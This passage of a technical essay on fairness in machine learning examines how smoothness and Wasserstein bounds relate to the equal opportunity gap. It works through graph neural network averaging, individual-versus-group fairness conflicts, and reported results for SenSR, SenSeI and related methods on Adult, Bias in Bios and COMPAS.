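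Flattening the head does not change this bound. When the head changes from z to 0.25 + 0.5z, L falls from 1 to 0.5, and a person who was 0.2 below the threshold is now 0.1 below it. Halving m as well keeps the same people within the margin and leaves L/m unchanged.

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, find a similar ratio in a different problem. They compare two versions of a model on the same people, such as an ordinary version and one with noise added to protect the privacy of the training data. A person's confidence margin is the score for their true label minus the highest score for any other label. With two classes, it measures how far the person is from the threshold. L measures how fast that margin can change as the model changes. The two versions' true-positive rates can differ by at most the distance between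 the models times the average ratio of L to the margin. Their proof also uses the fact that an average limits how often large values can occur. If every margin is large enough, no decision changes and the rates are identical.

### How small the distance has to be

If scores don't cluster too tightly, the margin can be eliminated from the bound. Let C be the highest density of qualified people's scores in group b. At most C × m of them can then score within m below the threshold. The best choice of m is √(L × W₁ / C), which gives

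$$\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_b \le 2\sqrt{C\,L\,W_1}.$$

Zhao proves this bound for whole groups. It holds at every threshold, but it is weak because of the square root: dividing the bound by 10 requires dividing L × W₁ by 100. In the worked example, C is 1/0.6 and the bound is 1.15, which rules nothing out because the gap between two rates can't exceed 1. Flattening halves L but doubles C, so the bound stays at 1.15.

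This weaker, square-root bound is familiar in probability theory. *Stein's method, smoothing and functional approximation* (2021) describes how it arises from replacing the jump at the threshold with a steep ramp, to which the bound for averages applies. The ramp gives a bound with a slightly better constant, √(2CLW₁), because people near the bottom of the ramp add little to the average. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, this becomes the bound in *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011), which limits the largest difference at any threshold to about 0.89 times √W₁. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022) gives general results of this type and also relies on a bounded density.

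A better proof could not remove the square root, because some groups reach the limit. Suppose group B's qualified members score evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, so that 10% of them are between 0.44 and 0.50. Group A's qualified members have the same scores, except that the matching 10% are all just above the 0.50 cutoff. These people score only 0.03 higher than their counterparts on average, so the average difference over all pairs is 0.003. But the true-positive rates are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, a gap that an auditor would almost entirely miss by comparing average scores.

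*Fair and Accurate Regression* reports that limiting the gap between groups in decisions, rather than scores, during training tends to produce models that place many people almost exactly on the decision boundary. A tiny change in their data can then flip their decisions, so a model that looks fair on the training data may violate demographic parity on new data. Penalties based on scores avoid this because a person's contribution to the penalty grows with their distance from the boundary, but they can also favour flat scores.

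The gap between groups in real data can be much smaller than in the worst case. Zhao tested a penalty on the W₁ distance between whole groups' representations on the Law School dataset, where the model predicts a number. Without the penalty, the shares of the two groups above a cut-off differed by up to 0.296, depending on the cut-off. With the strongest penalty, the largest difference was 0.048, while the overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. Flattening the predictions can't by itself explain the smaller gap, because rescaling every prediction in the same way leaves the largest difference unchanged. But the experiment compared whole groups, so it doesn't show how the rates changed among people with the same true outcome.

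### Distance relative to separation

To reduce the equal opportunity gap, an encoder has to bring the two groups' qualified members closer relative to the distance between qualified and unqualified people. The table below compares four versions of the worked example. Separation is the average score of qualified people, with both groups weighted equally, minus the average score of unqualified people.

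| Version | Gap in average score | Separation | Ratio | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| All scores flattened | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Qualified people in B raised by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Unqualified people lowered by 0.2, threshold 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Raising the scores of qualified people in group B has the same effect on the gap in average scores as flattening all scores. But only raising those scores changes any decisions, because it moves some qualified people above the threshold while leaving unqualified people's scores unchanged.

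In the last version, the qualified members of the two groups are as far apart as they were at the start. The encoder now recognises unqualified people better, so the lender can lower its threshold to 0.3 and still accept only a quarter of them. The lower threshold lets in all the qualified people in group A and 83% of those in group B. This improvement comes from better predictions rather than smoothness. Hardt and colleagues recommend seeking better predictions before adjusting any thresholds.

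The ratio is only a rough guide, since ratios of 0.4 and 0.5 have the same gap in the table, and the result also depends on how many people are near the threshold. But unlike the gap in average scores, the ratio can't be improved just by shrinking every difference. A penalty that draws together all similar people, qualified or not, may reduce the separation as fast as the distance between groups. A method that draws together only qualified people from different groups, while the training loss keeps them apart from unqualified people, targets the ratio directly.

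## When does smoothness leave the gap alone or widen it?

A model can treat similar people alike and still accept qualified people from one group far more often than those from another. This happens when the similarity metric places the two groups' qualified members far apart, or when training makes representations more similar only among people in the same group. Averaging over neighbours can also create a gap where there was none. A lender that closes a gap directly may have to treat people with equal scores differently.

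### The metric keeps the groups apart

Dwork and colleagues describe a protected group, S, that makes up a tenth of the population. Under a metric that tracks credit scores, everybody falls into one of two clusters, very close to the people in their own cluster and very far from those in the other. In a population of 1,000, the low-score cluster contains 90 of the 100 members of S and 90 of the 900 other people. A lender shows each cluster a different loan advertisement, with better terms for the high-score cluster. Similar people see the same advertisement, so the lender satisfies individual fairness. Yet only 10% of S sees the better offer, compared with 90% of everyone else.

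The example compares whole groups, but the arithmetic is the same for qualified people. If all 1,000 people would repay and the better offer counts as the good outcome, the equal opportunity gap is 0.8. Making the model smoother within each cluster would not reduce the gap, because the condition hardly restricts how differently the lender treats the two clusters. If the distance between the clusters is 1, the Wasserstein bound is also 0.8, since 80% of S would have to change clusters for the groups to match.

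Dwork and colleagues point out that a hostile lender could exploit such a metric. The lender could show people in the low-score cluster an offensive advertisement to drive them away. It would lose nearly all its business with S but keep 810 of the 900 other people, without treating similar people differently.

Requiring equal rates as well leaves the lender almost no choice. For members of S to see the better offer as often as others do, the lender must show it to most of the low-score cluster, including the 90 people there who are not in S. Everybody then has nearly the same chance of seeing each advertisement, whatever their credit score.

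### Similar pairs come from the same group

Even a metric that places people from different groups close together doesn't help if the training pairs never include one person from each group. Suppose half of group A's qualified members score 0.8 and half score 0.6, while half of group B's score 0.6 and half score 0.4. A developer pairs similar people only within each group and trains the model until all qualified members of a group get the same score. If the group averages don't change, every qualified member of A now scores 0.7 and every qualified member of B scores 0.5.

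| Threshold | True-positive rates before (A, B) | Gap before | True-positive rates after (A, B) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The gap in average scores stays at 0.2. But the gap in decisions, which was 0.5 at all four thresholds, is now 1 if the threshold lies between the two averages and 0 otherwise. Adding a few pairs from different groups may not change much. If one pair in ten joins a person in A to a person in B, and these pairs still differ by 0.2, the average difference over all pairs is only 0.02.

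This is a practical concern for graph neural networks, which use links between people, such as friendships, as a record of who is similar. Each layer of such a network replaces a person's representation with a weighted average over the person and their neighbours. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, describe this averaging as a step towards minimizing

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} \left\| \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{d_i+1}} - \frac{z_j}{\sqrt{d_j+1}} \right\|^2,$$

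where z_i is person i's representation and d_i is their number of neighbours. Apart from the scaling, this is the total squared difference between similar people.

People often befriend others from their own group, so much of the averaging happens within groups. In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on Pokec-z, a sample of users of a Slovak social network, with region as the sensitive attribute. They trained two networks without the users' region that differed only in whether they averaged over neighbours, then tried to predict region from each network's hidden layer. With the plain network's representations, the predictor assigned everyone to the larger group, so it had found almost no information about region. With the averaged representations, it did much better for users whose neighbours came mostly from the smaller group.

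Lin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network with random links, that averaging over an unbalanced neighbourhood brings people closer to the centre of their own group. They treat this closeness as a measure of bias, but by itself it shows only that each group has become more uniform. The equal opportunity gap also depends on where the groups' qualified members lie relative to the threshold. As a remedy, they sample neighbours so that each person averages over similar numbers from each group.

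Repeated averaging can remove differences within a group faster than differences between groups. Suppose everybody in group A scores 0.7 and everybody in group B scores 0.5, and each person averages over nine people from their own group and one from the other. The first round gives 0.68 and 0.52. Each round reduces the difference by a fifth, so after ten rounds it is about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.6, however, the model still accepts everybody in A and nobody in B. Differences within a group can disappear in one round if each person's neighbours are a representative sample of the group.

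Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, analyse these networks with the equations for how heat spreads. They conclude that if the difference between groups is among the slowest differences to fade, the network settles on a relatively unfair result. They add a term that makes this difference fade faster, which they tested for demographic parity. In theory, the framework can also express equalized odds, but that requires the true labels.

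### Averaging over neighbours creates a gap

Averaging can also turn a perfect set of decisions into an unfair one. Suppose all qualified people score 0.7, all unqualified people score 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Every decision is correct, so the equal opportunity gap is 0. A smoothing step then replaces each person's score with the average score of ten people, including that person.

| | Qualified among the ten | Unqualified among the ten | Score before | Score after |
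|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified person in A | 8 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| Qualified person in B | 2 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.38 |

The gap goes from 0 to 1. Qualified people in B lose their loans only because most of their neighbours are unqualified.

Neighbourhoods like these could arise if 80% of A and 20% of B were qualified and people had links only within their own group. If unqualified people had the same mix of neighbours, everybody in A would score 0.62 and everybody in B 0.38. Even a different threshold for each group could not then separate qualified from unqualified people.

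Making each person's new score a weighted average of their original score and the neighbourhood average can prevent this. If the original score has a weight of one half, qualified people in B score 0.54 and unqualified people in A score 0.46, so every decision is correct again. Any weight above 0.375 on the original score also makes every decision correct.

Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, studied people whose neighbours mostly have a different label from theirs. A qualified person in B is in this position in the example, since only one of their nine neighbours shares their label, compared with seven of nine in A. They tested data on crowd workers, American students and Slovak social network users. Fairness suffered when people with mostly different-label neighbours were in a network where most links join people with the same label,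 and when the mix of neighbours differed greatly from the training data. It worsened by up to 24% on the real networks and 30% on partly artificial ones. These figures are for demographic parity, so they don't show how much of the change affected qualified people.

The choice of training data can also widen the gap. *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a graph network tends to make similar predictions for people whose averaged features are close. A training example that is close to many other people can therefore pull their predictions towards its own class. If the training examples near group B are mostly unqualified people, the network is likely to misclassify more of B's qualified members as unqualified.

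Jiang and colleagues measured equal opportunity directly. They compared a plain network with five graph networks on three datasets. Two were Pokec samples, where the task was to predict a user's field of work and the groups were regions. The third covered about 400 NBA players, where the task was to predict whether a player earned more than the median salary and the groups were American and overseas players. The table gives the average gap over five runs, in percentage points.

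| Network | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no averaging | 2.2 | 3.4 | 18.0 |
| GCN | 2.4 | 5.2 | 17.5 |
| GAT | 2.9 | 7.5 | 13.0 |
| SGC | 4.8 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| APPNP | 5.7 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| JKNet | 1.8 | 0.7 | 20.3 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that averaging over neighbours amplifies bias, but the evidence on equal opportunity is mixed. Four of the five graph networks had a wider gap than the plain network on both Pokec samples, while three of the five had a narrower gap on the NBA data. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest is APPNP's on Pokec-z, where the gap rose from 2.2 to 5.7, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3. Keeping part of each person's original representation, as APPNP does, therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap.

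JKNet's gap of 0.7 on Pokec-n is also less impressive given its accuracy of 64%, compared with 72% for the plain network. *FairGSE* (2025) points out that a model that accepts everybody has no equal opportunity gap. Very deep graph networks can approach this state through over-smoothing, which makes everybody's representation nearly the same. The gap can therefore widen with some averaging and then close as the averaging increases.

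*FairSample* (2024) reports that deeper graph networks can have a smaller demographic parity gap, although accuracy stopped improving after two layers. It also found that adding links between groups reduced the gap with little change in accuracy, which suggests that the gap depends on who is linked to whom as well as on how much averaging takes place. But links carry information about both the task and group membership, as *FairProp* (2026) notes, so changing them to remove one kind can disturb the other.

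Other methods change the averaging or add a step after it. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding the representations of people from the other group and subtracting those of people from the same group. Jiang and colleagues' method averages over neighbours as usual, then moves the two groups' centres closer together. Its equal opportunity gaps on the three datasets were 1.7, 1.5 and 13.3, all smaller than the plain network's. Its accuracy was about the same as the plain network's on Pokec and higher on the NBA data.

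### Closing the gap can break smoothness

A lender that closes the gap with group thresholds may have to give up smoothness. In the earlier case, qualified people's scores are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0 in A and from 0.2 to 0.8 in B. Thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B make both true-positive rates 0.83, but if an applicant from each group scores 0.4, only the one from B gets a loan. Wu and colleagues call this a violation of individual fairness, but suggest it may be acceptable if the data are biased against a group or if the policy has a further goal, such as wider access to education.

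Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that the most accurate repair for demographic parity has the same problem. The repair adjusts a trained model's scores so that both groups have the same distribution, with the smallest possible average squared change. If the groups are the same size, each person's new score is the average of the two groups' scores at that person's rank within their group. Suppose everyone's scores in A run evenly from 0.4 to 1.0, and everyone's in B from 0.2 to 0.8. The repair lowers A's scores by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.1, so a person in A and a person in B who both had 0.6 end up with 0.5 and 0.7.

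Write f(y, a) for the new score of a person in group a whose original score was y. The uniform Lipschitz condition requires, for some constant K and for all scores and groups,

$$|f(y_1, a) - f(y_2, b)| \le K\,|y_1 - y_2|.$$

When two people have the same original score, the right-hand side is zero, so their new scores must be equal. The two people who started at 0.6 now have scores 0.2 apart, which violates the condition however large K is. Xu and Strohmer prove that, if scores vary continuously and the repair can handle every possible score in both groups, the repair always violates the condition unless demographic parity already holds.

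Stopping partway doesn't help, because even a tenth of the repair leaves the two people 0.02 apart, which is more than zero. Adding random noise that averages to zero doesn't help either, because their expected scores still differ.

A looser condition allows the repair. It requires only that people whose original scores are less than ε apart get new scores less than δ apart. If the repair moves no score by more than s, two people can end up at most 2s further apart than they started, so the repair meets the condition whenever δ is at least ε + 2s. In the example s is 0.1, so people who start less than 0.05 apart end up less than 0.25 apart. If δ exceeds ε by only 0.1, the lender can carry out half of the repair, which reduces the gap in average scores from 0.2 to 0.1.

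The guarantee may require a very large δ. When Xu and Strohmer predicted law students' grade averages with linear regression, they estimated that the repair could move a prediction by as much as 0.96. To guarantee that full parity is compatible with the looser condition, δ would have to exceed ε by about 1.9.

These theorems concern demographic parity, and only some of the reasoning carries over to equal opportunity. If the groups have different thresholds and each group has somebody whose score lies between the thresholds, the decisions violate the uniform Lipschitz condition for the same reason as before. But equal opportunity doesn't always require different thresholds, since a single threshold can give equal true-positive rates even when the groups' scores differ. So the theorem that the best repair must treat equal scores differently unless parity already holds doesn't directly apply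 to equal opportunity. Xu and Strohmer's result about partial repairs also covers only demographic parity.

The calculation behind the looser condition depends only on how far scores move, so it applies to any repair of scores, including one for equal opportunity. The condition is not useful for yes-or-no decisions, because two people's decisions either agree or differ by 1. If δ is 1 or less, people with equal scores must get the same decision, and if δ is above 1, any decisions are allowed.

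### Aligning the groups first

Dwork and colleagues respond to the conflict by relaxing the condition between groups, while still requiring a classifier to treat similar people alike within each group. They match the members of S with members of the other group, T, keeping the total distance small and giving similar members of S similar matches. They then find the best classifier for T, counting the lender's losses on both groups, and treat each member of S like their match. If a member of S has several matches, their chance of a loan is an average of their matches' chances.

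In the last example, the matching links each person in B to someone in A who scores 0.2 higher. A person in B with a score of 0.4 then has the same chance of a loan as a person in A with a score of 0.6. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, two people with equal scores but from different groups can differ by at most 0.2 in their chance of a loan. More generally, Dwork and colleagues prove that the average violation of the Lipschitz condition between groups is no larger than the average distance between matches.

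They argue that the relaxation makes sense when distances between groups are less reliable than distances within them. The matching also protects S better than requiring only equal acceptance rates, because a lender can't satisfy the matching by deliberately choosing the wrong members of S.

The method matches whole groups, so it equalizes acceptance rates. If base rates differ, this can create an equal opportunity gap, as it did when an encoder represented people by their rank within their group. A lender could instead learn the matching from past borrowers who repaid, and apply it to all new applicants. With qualified people's scores as in the example, this would add 0.2 to every score in B and close the gap. But the lender can't limit the correction to people who will repay, so it would also raise unqualified people's scores. If those scores were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 in both groups,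 the share of unqualified people in B who get loans would rise from 25% to 75% at a threshold of 0.5.

### Is the conflict in the metric?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness don't conflict in principle. Choosing a metric means deciding which differences between people should count, and that depends on what caused them. Binns imagines an admissions office concluding that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The office can then treat a 1500 in that group as similar to a 1600 in the other. If it believes instead that the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare the raw scores.

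Binns argues that each belief also has a matching group measure:

| Believed cause of the disparity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

The usual conflict comes from combining a raw metric with demographic parity, since the two rest on different beliefs. Combining an adjusted metric with equal calibration can also cause one. Binns adds that a belief in unjust structures could also justify equalizing false-positive or false-negative rates, and equal false-negative rates are the same as equal opportunity.

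Xu and Strohmer's theorem fits this account. Their condition measures similarity by the original score, but their repair gives the same new score to people with the same rank in their own group. If similarity were measured by that rank, the repair would treat similar people identically. Xu and Strohmer similarly describe the conflict as one between relative similarity, within a person's own group, and absolute similarity, across everybody.

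Binns explains why a gap that a metric permits may or may not be unjust, but the mathematical conflict remains once someone has fixed the metric. Binns also accepts that people can dispute assumptions about what caused a disparity, and that in some cases the right response may be not to use a model at all.

Equal opportunity adds a difficulty because the cause of a disparity can affect the labels as well as the features. In Binns's lending example, a bank finds that women in its records repaid less often than men, partly because clerks gave men more leeway on late payments. The bank could adjust its metric so that a woman with a few late payments counts as similar to a man with a clean record. But some women recorded as defaulters would have repaid if given the same leeway. The bank would have to correct their labels too, or its true-positive rate for women would leave out these women.

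## What happened when models were trained to ignore sensitive differences?

One way to stop a metric from keeping two groups apart is to build it to ignore the differences between them. Yurochkin and colleagues did this in Sensitive Subspace Robustness (SenSR), a training method that treats two people as comparable if they differ only in ways that predict a protected attribute. On the Adult income data, SenSR cut the gap between men and women by more than half but lost some accuracy. Later tests make it doubtful that smoothness alone narrowed the gap, and methods that target the gap directly have narrowed it with less loss of accuracy.

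### Training on the worst comparable person

SenSR starts by learning which differences to ignore. For Adult, Yurochkin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts gender from a person's other features, such as occupation and hours worked. The regression's weights define a direction in feature space, and moving a person's data along it makes the regression likelier to guess "man". The metric ignores this direction, along with the gender and race columns themselves. If P projects onto the ignored directions, the distance between two people is given by

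$$d(x,x')^2 = (x-x')^\top (I-P)\,(x-x').$$

A man and a woman who differ only along ignored directions are at distance zero, however different their raw features are.

The next step imitates a correspondence study, in which researchers send employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. SenSR looks for the changes to the training data that hurt the model most while keeping people comparable, and trains the model to do well even then. It minimizes

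$$\max_{Q:\;W(Q,D)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell],$$

where D is the training data, Q is an altered version of it, ℓ is the model's loss, and W is the least average squared distance needed to turn D into Q. Changing a label has infinite cost, so everybody keeps their true label. This maximum equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_x\big[\ell(x,y_i)-\lambda\, d(x,x_i)^2\big]\Big\},$$

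which allows a separate search for each person, with λ as a price on distance. The computer alters each person's features to raise the loss as much as possible after paying that price. It then raises λ if the average squared distance exceeds ε, lowers it otherwise, and updates the model on the altered people.

Suppose a model's log-odds of a high income are q + 0.8g, where q sums up the relevant features and g is a person's position along an ignored direction. The model gives a high earner with q = 0.5 and g = 1 a probability of 0.79, for a log loss of 0.24. Moving g to −1 carries no penalty and lowers the probability to 0.43, which raises the loss to 0.85. Training on the altered example, still labeled a high earner, reduces the weight on g. For low earners, the search for a higher loss moves g the other way, and training again reduces the weight. Once the weight is zero, changing g no longer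 raises the loss.

SenSR keeps a person's label when it alters their data, which matters for equal opportunity. For example, it makes a high-earning man's data look more like a woman's and trains the model to still classify him as a high earner. This is close to the pairing of qualified people used in the Wasserstein bound, except that one member of each pair is an altered copy of the other. If real high-earning women differ from high-earning men in ways that the metric doesn't ignore, the two groups can still get different scores.

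SenSR trains the encoder and head as a whole to ignore sensitive differences. It also puts no condition on the hidden layer, so it tests the claim about similar representations only through its effect on predictions.

### Income predictions on the Adult data

Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether each of 45,222 people earned at least $50,000, using ten random splits into 80% training and 20% test data. Balanced accuracy averages the share of high earners and the share of low earners whom the model classifies correctly. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when "husband" becomes "wife" in their data, or the reverse. Each gap is a root mean square over the two income classes.

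| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 0.868 | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.068 | 0.055 |

Projection deletes the ignored directions from the data before ordinary training. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second network trained to predict the protected attribute from the model's output.

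The published results don't show which of the two gaps belongs to the high earners, and neither do Romanov and colleagues' figures for Adult. The table gives the larger gap and an approximate value for the smaller one, calculated from the root mean square.

| Method | Gender, larger gap | Gender, smaller gap | Race, larger gap | Race, smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.216 | 0.13 | 0.105 | 0.07 |
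| Adversarial debiasing | 0.110 | 0.04 | 0.078 | 0.06 |
| SenSR | 0.087 | 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.04 |

For gender, the equal opportunity gap, measured among high earners, fell from at least 0.13 with ordinary training to at most about 0.09 with SenSR. For race, it may have fallen from 0.105 to 0.04, or barely changed, from 0.07 to 0.067. It's also unclear whether SenSR reduced the gap for gender more than adversarial debiasing did, since that gap could be 0.04 with debiasing and 0.087 with SenSR.

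SenSR's four-point loss in balanced accuracy means it classified either high earners or low earners correctly at least four points less often. Part of the improvement may therefore be levelling down, in which a gap narrows because the better-off group does worse. We can't tell this from the size of a gap alone. Adversarial debiasing achieved 87% of SenSR's reduction in the gender gap and lost only 1.4 points of balanced accuracy.

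The projection results suggest that ignoring sensitive differences is not enough. A model trained on projected data is completely insensitive to the ignored directions, yet its gender gap was still 0.145. Projection reduced the race gap by about three-quarters as much as SenSR did, but the gender gap by only 30% as much. SenSR's larger reductions could be because it also guards against small changes in every other direction, or because it fits the training labels less closely.

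Projection can leave a gap partly because logistic regression finds the direction that best predicts gender, which need not be the direction in which men and women differ most on average. Suppose men's and women's averages differ by 1 on each of two unrelated, bell-curved features, and the second feature has twice the standard deviation of the first within each gender. The regression then gives the first feature four times the weight of the second. Deleting that direction reduces the distance between the two groups' averages only from 1.41 to 0.73.

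Using income labels to learn the metric changed the result only slightly. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) counted two people as comparable if they were in the same income class but of opposite gender, and as incomparable if their income classes differed. They fitted a distance to these pairs, then removed the gender direction from it as before. SenSR with this distance had a gender gap of 0.065 and a race gap of 0.044, at a balanced accuracy of 79.4%.

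### Penalizing changes in output

SenSR ties fairness to accuracy because it judges a model by its loss on altered people. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, separated the two. Their method, Sensitive Set Invariance (SenSeI), minimizes L(h) + ρR(h), where L is the ordinary loss of model h, ρ is a weight that the developer chooses, and R is a penalty on changes in output:

$$R(h)=\max_{(X,X'):\;\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X')\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[D\big(h(X),h(X')\big)\big].$$

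X is a real person and X′ an altered version of that person. D is the mean squared difference between the model's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities. As with SenSR, an equivalent form puts a price on distance and allows a separate search for each person:

$$R(h)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\big[D\big(h(X),h(x')\big)-\lambda\, d(X,x')\big]\Big\}.$$

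The penalty makes no use of the true label, so flattening all the outputs reduces it, and only the ordinary loss discourages this.

Yurochkin and Sun prove that if R is at most δ, the share of people whose output can change by τ or more within distance ε is at most δ/τ. With δ = 0.02 and τ = 0.2, that share is at most 10%, but the bound doesn't limit which people are in it. In the lending example, 10% of the 2,000 applicants is 200 people, enough to include every creditworthy applicant in group B.

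On Adult, with a heavy penalty of ρ = 40, SenSeI reduced the gender gap to 0.043, and the larger of the two class gaps was 0.053. The equal opportunity gap for gender is one of those two class gaps, so it was about 0.05 at most, below SenSR's worst case. But balanced accuracy fell to 76.8%, six percentage points below ordinary training, and the race gap of 0.054 was no real improvement on SenSR's.

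### Biographies and online comments

The trade-off was better on the occupation data from *Bias in Bios*. Yurochkin and Sun turned about 400,000 biographies into vectors with BERT, a language model that represents a text as a list of numbers, and trained a network to predict people's occupations. To learn the metric, they swapped male and female pronouns in each biography and took the 25 main directions in which the vectors changed. They also tested counterfactual logit pairing, which skips the search and penalizes any difference in output between a biography and its swapped copy.

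| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction after swap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 94.2% | 0.120 |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | 84.1% | 97.4% | 0.087 |
| SenSR | 84.2% | 97.6% | 0.087 |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% | 0.086 |

The root-mean-square gap across occupations fell by 28% with no loss of accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender can help a model avoid misleading correlations between gender and occupation. The elaborate search did almost no better than the plain swap.

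SenSeI reduced the model's sensitivity to gendered words much more than it reduced the gender gap, most of which remained. When the test swapped pronouns, titles and names, the average squared change in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 with ordinary training and 0.003 with SenSeI. Male and female surgeons' biographies presumably also differ in ways that swapping these words doesn't change, perhaps in the specialties or employers they mention.

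For toxic comments, two versions of a comment counted as similar if they differed only in an identity word, such as "gay" or "straight". SenSeI raised the share of comments whose prediction stayed the same across all 50 versions from 62% to 77%, while balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.1%. The standard deviation of accuracy across nine identity groups fell from 0.081 to 0.052. It fell to 0.059 with SenSR and 0.056 with counterfactual logit pairing, both of which had slightly better balanced accuracy than SenSeI.

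These are differences in accuracy, which depends on both how often the model clears inoffensive comments and how often it catches toxic ones. Equal opportunity here concerns only the first rate.

### Smoothness under the wrong distance

The results of a word-sentiment test depended heavily on the distance used. Yurochkin and colleagues gave people's names to their network for rating words as positive or negative. With ordinary training, the average log-odds of being positive were 7.01 higher for names common among white Americans than for names common among African Americans, which corresponds to odds about 1,100 times as high.

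| Method | Accuracy | Race gap in log-odds | Gender gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 |
| Robust training, straight-line distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 |
| Projection | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| SenSR | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The second and fourth rows use the same kind of worst-case training but measure distance differently. With straight-line distance, the search can alter a word's vector slightly in any direction, but it rarely reaches a name from the other group. SenSR's learned metric ignores the 50 main directions in which a list of 11,000 baby names varies, so the search can turn one name into something like another without adding any distance. Training with straight-line distance left more than half of the race gap, while training with SenSR's metric removed nearly all of it.

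A name has no true sentiment, so nobody can calculate a true-positive rate for these groups of names. Log-odds shrink when a model makes all its outputs less extreme, which may explain some of the fall from 7.01 to 3.88.

The learned metric can also be too narrow. When Yurochkin and colleagues built it from the 94 names used in the test, the race gap fell further, to 0.11. But the scores for a sentence about going for Italian food and the same sentence about Mexican food differed by 1.11, compared with 0.23 when the metric was built from the longer list.

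### More consistent models with the same gap

If smoothness drove the reduction in the gap, models that treat comparable people more alike should tend to have smaller gaps. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) measured both on the same models, so its results can be used to check this. Its loss ratio is a model's loss on an altered version of a person divided by its loss on the original, averaged over people. A ratio of 1 means that the search for alterations found none that raised the loss. The paper treats ratios above 1.25 as unfair, by analogy with the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines.

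Its group measure averages the difference in true-positive rates and the difference in false-positive rates. The table gives the absolute value of that average for gender on Adult and for race on COMPAS, over ten splits each. Which COMPAS outcome is coded as positive doesn't affect these values, because swapping the labels changes only the sign of the average. The third method trains directly for equalized odds.

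| Method | Adult: balanced accuracy | Adult: loss ratio | Adult: gender difference | COMPAS: balanced accuracy | COMPAS: loss ratio | COMPAS: race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7% | 3.68 | 0.151 | 67.5% | 2.39 | 0.260 |
| Projection | 82.5% | 1.66 | 0.147 | 64.1% | 1.16 | 0.227 |
| Equalized-odds training | 80.0% | 5.71 | 0.001 | 65.2% | 1.76 | 0.037 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0.074 | 64.0% | 1.10 | 0.237 |

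On Adult, projection more than halved the loss ratio and left the gender difference almost unchanged. Equalized-odds training removed the difference while making the model treat comparable people less alike than before. It was also 3.5 points more accurate than SenSR. (Opposite differences in true-positive and false-positive rates can cancel in this measure, so 0.001 doesn't prove that both were zero.)

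The clearest failure was on COMPAS, where SenSR passed the individual fairness test in all ten splits but the race difference fell only from 0.260 to 0.237. The features include a defendant's number of prior offences and age bracket. If these still separate the groups when the metric ignores the sensitive directions, a smooth model can treat the groups differently.

*Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) reports a somewhat larger effect on COMPAS. Its columns for root-mean-square and maximum gaps appear to be swapped, since a root-mean-square gap can't exceed the maximum. If so, SenSR reduced the root-mean-square race gap from 0.228 to 0.159, while accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.2%.

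The same paper adapts the idea to boosted decision trees, which make predictions by adding up many small trees. Trees change their output in jumps, so the search can't follow a slope and instead looks among the people in the training data. On Adult, the method reduced the gender gap from 0.166 to 0.114 and balanced accuracy from 84.4% to 81.5%. Spouse consistency barely changed, from 0.942 to 0.944. Projection reduced the gap further, to 0.069, but lowered balanced accuracy to 78.7% and spouse consistency to 0.881, so the more consistent model again had the larger gap.

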